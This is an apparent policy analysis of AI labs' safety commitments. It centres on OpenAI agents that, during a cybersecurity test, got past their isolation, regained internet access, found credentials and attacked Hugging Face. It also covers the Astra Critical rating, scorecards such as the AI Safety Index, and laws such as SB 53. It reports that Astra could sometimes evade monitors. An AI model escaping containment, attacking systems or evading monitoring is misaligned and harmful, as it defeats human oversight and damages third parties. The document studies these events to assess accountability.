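| 4–5 July | Stopped | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs. |
| 7 July | Resumed | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Missed | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 10–12 July | Missed | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems. |
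| 16 July | Disclosed | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly. |
| 19–20 July | Noticed and stopped | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect its models to the attack. |
| 21 July | Disclosed | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | Disclosed | OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, publish their own. |

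The promise to review safeguards applies most closely to these events. OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access more than seven weeks before the alert of 19 July, which is reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected. It investigated the alert of 27 June and made repairs in July, but it restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. It now says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". By its own account, then, OpenAI did not respond as early as the promise was meant to ensure. However, the promise appears in a passage about safeguards for deployed models, so it arguably does not cover a test environment.

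The clause in dispute in February applies here too. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High for cybersecurity. The models hacked unsupervised for several days, so it would be hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could still say that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", although Not For Private Gain cites figures of about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and around 700 taking part in the attack. If that reading is correct, OpenAI's framework had a serious gap, because it did not require misalignment safeguards for some of the company's most dangerous work.

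OpenAI's monitoring followed a similar pattern. Before the incident, it was checking the written reasoning of a significant majority of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its largest training runs, but not of models in the hacking tests. Its March post was about coding agents, so the omission probably didn't break any specific promise. But the safeguards already existed, which makes the omission hard to reconcile with a general claim to put safety first. When OpenAI later applied the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers to similar tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made with hindsight, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate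 how avoidable the attack was.

The known facts changed as OpenAI disclosed more. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the warnings from May and June, which it may not have pieced together by then. Anyone who judged OpenAI's conduct from that announcement would have been much more favorable than someone who waited for the August report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the timeline as the interesting part of that report.

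OpenAI kept the disclosure promises that outsiders could check. In July it said that METR and Redwood would publish their findings, and on 18 August it promised a technical report within weeks. Both reports appeared on 26 August. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The two reviewers therefore could not judge how staff had handled the earlier warnings, and almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

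The law may not have required even that much. California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and The Next Web reports that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the dates critics now rely on. It had less choice about disclosing the attack, because Hugging Face had already made it public and reported it to the authorities.

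OpenAI has since promised that staff will be expected to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe monitoring alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would reverse the default on 27 June, when the people on call needed a reason to stop the test. Only OpenAI sees the alerts, so outsiders would need a log of alerts and responses to check whether staff follow the rule.

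On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it had shown it could run them safely. OpenAI evidently continued to test hacking ability, because on 7 August it announced results from the previous few days, though it said it was adopting stricter controls. The demand to stop was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, which requires it to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Without those tests, OpenAI might not have learned that its next model had crossed the highest threshold.

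### Astra and the promise to halt

That model was Astra, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not worked out how to handle such a model, but it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

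The events of 2026 ran as follows:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
- On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
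- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September, it released Astra.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but a model reached Critical first. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a broader account of its safeguards from training through deployment, followed on 18 November. OpenAI broke no firm promise by not updating the framework first, but the framework's lack of any standard for Critical models was acceptable only because an update was supposed to add one in time.

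Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect only when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, on 1 September, the company could say it had already specified the safeguards and had no need to halt. But under the framework, models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level also need extra safeguards, and by 7 August OpenAI thought Astra might already have reached that level. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped development until it had specified the safeguards, but it stopped only part of the work. It wrote on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluation already met its new requirements, while a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused.

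OpenAI could reply that it had specified the controls by 7 August, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of model weights and monitoring of all Astra's agents. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these measures when it needed them, although the framework had envisaged standards written in advance. The objection is fair, and it matters for checking the promise, because a standard has to include a way to tell whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI says in its framework that it will set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its posts on Astra gave results without the thresholds.

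OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tricks that worked on the model itself fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, and OpenAI had further filters around the model. But a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if Astra had refused 85% of the requests, or any other share.

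A more obscure promise in the framework concerns models that are able and inclined to undermine their safeguards. If a High or Critical model shows such an ability, OpenAI's case for its safeguards is supposed to hold up despite it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, when the company had most reason to play down unfavourable findings, disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the three safeguards OpenAI had said it relied on, along with alignment and security. In its defence, OpenAI said that Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials and Astra in none. That defence addresses Astra's inclination but not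 its ability, which the framework also covers.

The pauses still disrupted OpenAI's work. The company held back its largest training run, moved staff to security and safety work, and described the delays to its research as substantial. The Preparedness Framework may not be the only cause. OpenAI has said that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so it may have begun before the company suspected that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. An embarrassing attack, a dangerous new model and angry state officials all came within the same few weeks, so outsiders can't tell which of them caused the slowdown, or whether the promise alone would have been enough.

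Even a clear case of a lab keeping such a promise would be limited evidence, because the occasions are so rare. Astra is the only model OpenAI has declared Critical since it published its first framework in December 2023. Suppose one lab always keeps its difficult promises and another keeps half of them. The first lab is only twice as likely as the second to keep any single promise. It is 32 times as likely to keep five in a row, if each decision is independent, but at the present rate five occasions could take many years to arise. The occasions that become public are also a biased sample. A lab that wanted to avoid a halt could conclude that its model fell just short of the threshold, and outsiders might never learn that the promise had come close to applying. To its credit, OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, announcing a possible Critical rating while the evidence was still preliminary.

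The promise to halt may also be weakening. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework, the narrower document OpenAI wrote for regulators, does not include it. That framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI releases to the public, whereas the Hugging Face attack and the August pause both concerned work inside the company.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Other labs' models also attacked real systems during tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. The press reported a similar incident at Meta on 5 August. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to mistakes by an outside vendor, which had left models in environments that weren't properly sealed off. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had to get past the barriers around them, and did so in large,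 coordinated groups. The same kind of behaviour had also appeared during training, where it risked teaching a model that such conduct is rewarded.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of these in scope, sophistication and impact. The group is not neutral about OpenAI, but the details it gives support the ranking. The vendor's mistakes do not fully excuse Anthropic and Meta, because a lab that promises to test its models safely is still responsible for checking the environment it rents.

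Three leading labs reported such incidents within a few weeks, so an escape during testing is weak evidence that any one of them has drifted, since it may happen at careful labs too. A lab's handling of warnings is more revealing, and OpenAI compares badly on this because it saw signs of trouble in May and carried on. But it saw those signs only because its staff and tools detected them. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's was the only one of these incidents discovered early. A lab that monitored its models less closely would have missed the warnings, and its record would have looked better as a result.

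## Scorecards and public trackers

Checking one promise against one release takes a lot of reading, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, so most people who want to compare labs will look for a grade instead. A scorecard grades several labs against one set of indicators at a given date. A tracker is a running public record of commitments, policy edits or compliance. Academics, campaigners and a few volunteers produce them, and each group chooses its own questions, evidence and weights. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on one scorecard and seventh of 13 on another.

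### Eight promises, 30 questions

The 2023 White House commitments came with no instructions for checking them. To score the 16 signers, Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the eight promises into yes-or-no questions. Four of the questions came from the seventh promise, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For a yes on the first, they required a company to name a trust and safety team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks, and only Google and Inflection did both.

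Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled its own score. The two researchers agreed in 363 of 480 cases (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average score was 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI led Anthropic by one question, but the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven questions per company, so the order of those two means little.

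Companies did worst on the promise to protect unreleased model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each with two of the three points. Since undisclosed compliance scored zero, the 17% measures what companies have said about their security, not how good it is. A company may have good reasons to say little, because a detailed account could help a thief, and some signers hardly develop models. But for each of the three questions, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have safely said more.

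Some of the scoring was generous. The average on watermarking was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got all four points anyway. Five companies scored 11 of 30 overall (37%). Any of them that made no such models would score 7 of 26 (27%) without those four questions. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

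The scores are now out of date, because the companies have since released several generations of models and, in many cases, rewritten their safety policies. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better.

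### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, including many they never promised to adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

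Seven outside reviewers read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C+ is 2.3), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Every domain therefore counts equally, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed indicators evenly, each of the four indicators on safety frameworks would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up less than 2%.

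The table also gives overall grades from two earlier editions. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
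| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and the labs' own documents support this. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the overall scores of all four companies rose between July 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic earned the best grade for its safety framework. This is possible because reviewers grade everything a lab currently does against a fixed standard, so a lab can withdraw its most demanding promise and still improve its grade by publishing more, testing more or writing a more detailed policy. The reviewers' comments are therefore more useful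 for detecting drift than the trend in the grades.

### Comparing one edition with the next

The institute published its first index in late 2024. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum.

The two latest editions are the easiest to compare. For the July 2026 edition, the institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two to the Current Harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. The panel was nearly the same, with one new member.

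Small changes still mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the C+ cutoff of 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and three of them marked OpenAI down by one step, say from B to B-, its overall score would fall by about that much.

xAI's fall from D to F is more substantial. It lost at least 0.35 points overall, and the new indicators could explain that alone only if xAI had previously earned a C or better for current harms. The reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time, so some of the drop may reflect silence.

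DeepSeek's grades are a reason for caution about the method. Its score rose from 0.37 to a D, which requires at least 1.0, and fell back to 0.47 within a year. Its conduct probably did not improve and worsen that quickly. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its July 2025 edition that it scored companies on norms such as self-governance, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It has since given reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and they may have differed over how much credit a company deserves for following the law.

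### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose about their main models, from the training data to the effects on users. Its 100 questions included how a company divides its computing power among its teams. Outsiders lack this figure for safety research. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The December 2025 edition is the latest.

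The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The scoring process changed in both 2024 and 2025, so these differences don't cleanly measure changes in what companies did. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out new information on about 17 questions per company. In 2025 they changed the questions for the first time and, the report says, raised the standard for several of them. A company that disclosed the same facts in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

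Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6) fell much less under the same new questions. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved. Someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions to separate the effect of reduced disclosure from that of the new questions.

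### Who keeps the trackers going

Scorecards start to go out of date as soon as they are published. Trackers are meant to stay current, but they do so only if someone keeps updating them.

AI Lab Watch listed steps that AI labs should take and graded each lab on whether it had taken them. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), the launch post, described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". In the discussion of the post, Stein-Perlman agreed that a version meant to attract attention would need more widely accepted criteria, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which appeared later that year, has the organisation and the experts. AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025, and Stein-Perlman now lists it as a previous project. The institute had relied on it for a record of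 the labs' safety research and had to add the newer papers itself.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on their 2024 promise to publish a safety framework. At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that 10 of the 16 original signers had fallen short and that the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Seven labs have since revised their frameworks, so a grade may apply to an older version. The group's policy monitor, which logs edits to the labs' documents, is more useful for finding drift because it records both the old and new wording.

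The Seoul promise is one of the few that outsiders can check by looking for a document. By METR's 2025 count, twelve of the twenty signers had published one. Mistral and Z.ai, both original signers, still had none when the Future of Life Institute published its grades in July 2026, about 17 months after the deadline. Without a list of signers, few people would have noticed that these two were missing.

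*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs statements by AI companies and their leaders with later statements or conduct that ControlAI considers inconsistent. In September 2025, its newest items were from 2024 and it listed an outdated $80 billion valuation for OpenAI, so it works better as an archive than as a tracker.

The entries also vary in strength. One contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with its announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If the first statement is accurate, the company's later conduct plainly conflicts with its commitment. Another contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that AGI would change the world less than people think. Altman changed his opinion, or at least his emphasis, but he didn't break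 a promise. Several more contrast a company's general support for regulation with its lobbying against particular rules. Such lobbying may be hypocritical, but a company can want regulation and sincerely think a given bill is bad.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 7th of 13 | C |
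| Anthropic | 80% | 4th | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 5th | C |
| Meta | 67% | 9th | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 1st | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 8th | F |
| xAI | – | joint 12th | F |

The scores differ mostly because the scorecards cover different topics. Wang and colleagues asked largely about testing, reporting and security, where OpenAI publishes a lot. The Transparency Index has 34 questions about the data, labour, computing power and other resources used to build a model, about which OpenAI discloses little. IBM publishes a lot about those resources but little about testing, reporting and security. DeepSeek ranks above Meta on transparency but fails on safety, since a company can describe its model openly without having a plan for the dangers.

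The dates also matter because OpenAI's 83% score covers its conduct before it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while its C grade takes that revision into account.

The scorecards agree in placing Meta below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they are not fully independent of one another. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and the study's method came from the index. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators on safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, whose staff also contributed to the study by Stelling and colleagues. Several good grades for one lab may therefore rest partly on a single reading of its documents.

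### Advocates' criteria and open models

The Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Some of the indicators reflect this, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, so it apparently defines a conflict narrowly. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much any one reviewer affected the result.

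The institute publishes its evidence and domain grades, so sceptics can recalculate the scores. Removing the existential safety domain, the one most closely tied to the institute's own concerns, would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9, a B-, but leave the top four companies in the same order. The choice of criteria affects how poorly the industry scores more than how the leading labs rank.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argues that customers can adjust an open model and add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine it. It also sees a risk in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Its complaint about the index has some basis, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very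 hard once customers have the weights.

But most of Mistral's failures have nothing to do with open weights. A company that releases its models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and Mistral had published neither. Scorecards can also reward openness. In the Transparency Index, the five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points and the eight others about 35. Wan and colleagues classed Mistral's flagship model of that year as closed.

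### Disclosure and conduct

A lab that writes well about safety can score higher than one that follows safe practices but publishes little about them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It does not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns readers not to treat the grades as certification of how safely a model behaves.

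OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much a company's conduct can differ from what it discloses. In July 2026 the company ranked first in that domain for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The same month, its models attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the public did not know about them. The reviewers correctly graded the breadth of OpenAI's testing on the evidence they had, which did not show how securely the company ran the tests.

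Scorecards can also miss how customers use a company's technology. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasts Anthropic's first place with reports linking its technology to an attack on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that such use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If he did not know, reviewers working from public documents had little chance of finding out.

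Grading companies on what they disclose can also penalise candour. The institute found that only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use of a model. OpenAI had admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute advised it to evaluate risks earlier. The advice is sensible, but the companies that said nothing avoided this criticism.

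One alternative is to test the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models fared worst, which counts against Mistral's argument. Such tests do not depend on a company's account of itself, but they cannot show whether the company kept a promise about staffing, security or the timing of its tests. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

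### Whether tracking discourages promises

Publicising broken promises may lead labs to make fewer promises. A company that signed the White House commitments and kept half of them has a mediocre score on a public list, while xAI, which did not sign, has no score. Suppose Calder, the invented lab, makes ten promises and keeps eight, while a rival makes two and keeps both. Calder scores 80% and the rival scores 100%, although Calder kept four times as many promises. Calder's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less.

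Some of the labs' edits fit this account, such as the changes from "will" to "may" and xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty. But the labs had other reasons to loosen their promises, including competition, cost and new laws that made published frameworks enforceable. Labs also added many new commitments in the revisions that Zhu studied, which suggests that scrutiny has not stopped them from making promises, although they probably prefer wording that nobody can score.

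A scorecard's design can reduce this incentive. Counting only broken promises favors companies that make none, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave poor grades to the four companies with no safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues took points from labs that softened their wording. A scorer could combine these approaches by asking every company about the same practices, whether or not it had promised them. A clear commitment would earn some credit and evidence that the company had kept it would earn more, so Calder would score well above its rival.

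Labs can also respond to bad grades by refusing to cooperate. Of the companies that the Transparency Index researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. By contrast, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that more than half the companies now take part in its survey, after little interest at first, and that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions." He has an obvious incentive to say so, though the participation figure is public.

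Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five placed in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, scorecards can push a careless lab towards the industry's usual practice but give a leading lab little reason to promise more than its rivals do.

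## Laws and outside audits that check published promises

A poor grade on a scorecard embarrasses a lab but has no legal effect. Since January 2026, California can fine a large lab that breaks its own safety framework, and the European Union has comparable rules. Regulators can act on a broken promise only if someone finds out what the lab did. Outside assessors began to get that kind of access to OpenAI only in late 2026, and the company keeps considerable control over what they see and publish.

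### How California makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets labs decide most of what they promise and then requires them to keep those promises. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The company describes its own approach, and the law sets no minimum standard for any subject.

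| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Review at least once a year | Everyone |
| Publish a materially changed framework with a justification | 30 days after the change | Everyone |
| Publish a report on each new model, with its risk assessments | At or before release | Everyone |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
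| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office, or police or another authority in the urgent cases |

Labs also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Labs may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years.

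A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a group like the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, can complain but can't sue. The penalty is small for the biggest labs; Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged $1 million about every 12 minutes. A court ruling that a lab had broken its safety promises would probably hurt the lab more than the penalty.

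Under SB 53, a lab must follow its published framework but can loosen it, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Suppose Calder, the invented lab, promises in its framework to give outside testers thirty days with every new model. If it gives them nine, it has broken the law. If it first changes "thirty days" to "appropriate time", nine days may be lawful.

The 30-day deadline also lets a lab act on a change before publishing it. Calder could adopt the weaker wording on 1 March, release a model on 10 March after nine days of testing, and publish the change on 31 March. On release day, the published framework would still commit Calder to thirty days of testing, and a court might have to decide which version Calder had to follow.

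### What California has enforced

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on older laws. He is seeking $2,500 per violation under those laws, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. But the older laws also let him ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 lets him seek only a fine when a company breaks its safety framework.

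The attack itself did not trigger SB 53's duty to report. As Pho reported, the state concluded that it fell below the threshold, and the definitions explain why. The California Legislature limited critical safety incidents to four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
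- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying. Its exception for tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, in addition to getting past its barriers, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

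Even an incident that meets the threshold may stay hidden from the public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. Under SB 53, the state may learn of more incidents without outsiders learning which lab had them.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework and assess it at least every twelve months. Zhu notes that they must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's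 yearly worldwide turnover, but under its timetable the EU could not impose them until August 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a similar law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, New York and Illinois both have stronger requirements than California.

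### One document for the law, another for readers

When a law makes the promises in a document binding, a lab has a reason to leave some of them out. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in California and Europe and kept its Preparedness Framework.

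OpenAI's newer document is narrower than its Preparedness Framework in at least two ways. It omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the framework also covers some internal use. SB 53 requires a lab to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so Bonta could challenge the document if that description were missing or empty.

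The difference on third-party testing probably matters less, because the Preparedness Framework already leaves the use of outside evaluators largely up to OpenAI. SB 53 requires a regulatory framework to describe how the lab uses third parties, and a similarly loose description could satisfy that requirement.

OpenAI published the narrower document about three months after the Midas Project argued that the company had broken the law by violating its Preparedness Framework. The timing suggests that OpenAI was trying to limit its liability. However, Anthropic separated its two documents before anyone had accused it of violating SB 53, so the practice may simply be what lawyers advise. It is also reasonable to keep the documents separate because a lab can set itself difficult or experimental goals more freely in a voluntary policy if missing one doesn't lead to a fine.

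Moving a promise between the two documents can strengthen it. Anthropic's commitments on security audits are now in the document it wrote to comply with the law, so the attorney general may be able to enforce them, though Zhu grouped this move with weakenings and removals.

It is still unsettled how far the fuller documents fall outside the law. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a lab writes elsewhere. The ban would apply most clearly to a sentence about current practice, such as "we give outside testers thirty days", which is true or false when the lab publishes it. A promise about future conduct is harder to call false, unless the lab never meant to keep it.

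### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a lab to justify a material modification but not to identify each promise it has changed. The EU's changelog requirement comes closer, but a lab can satisfy it with a sentence about a general theme. Calder could write that it had updated its approach to outside testing in light of experience, which gives a reason of sorts but doesn't reveal that the thirty-day period was removed. Zhu wants the law to impose an "enumeration duty", which would require labs to list material changes and their direction. Calder would then have to write that "appropriate time" had replaced "thirty days" and that the new promise was weaker.

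The existing duties have not visibly made labs more open about their edits. On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions made before SB 53 took effect (92 of 153), compared with 67% in the five made after (160 of 239). Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may fall outside the duty, since the company has a separate document for SB 53, but the later figure is still 67% without Anthropic's revision (102 of 153).

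The main objection is that labs could comply in form without informing anyone. Zhu gives the example of a redline that marks every edit without flagging the material ones. Zhu suggests that this would satisfy the duty mechanically, but labs would also have to state a direction, which a redline alone does not do. A lab could also hide one serious retreat in a list of 80 small changes, or decide that an awkward change was not material.

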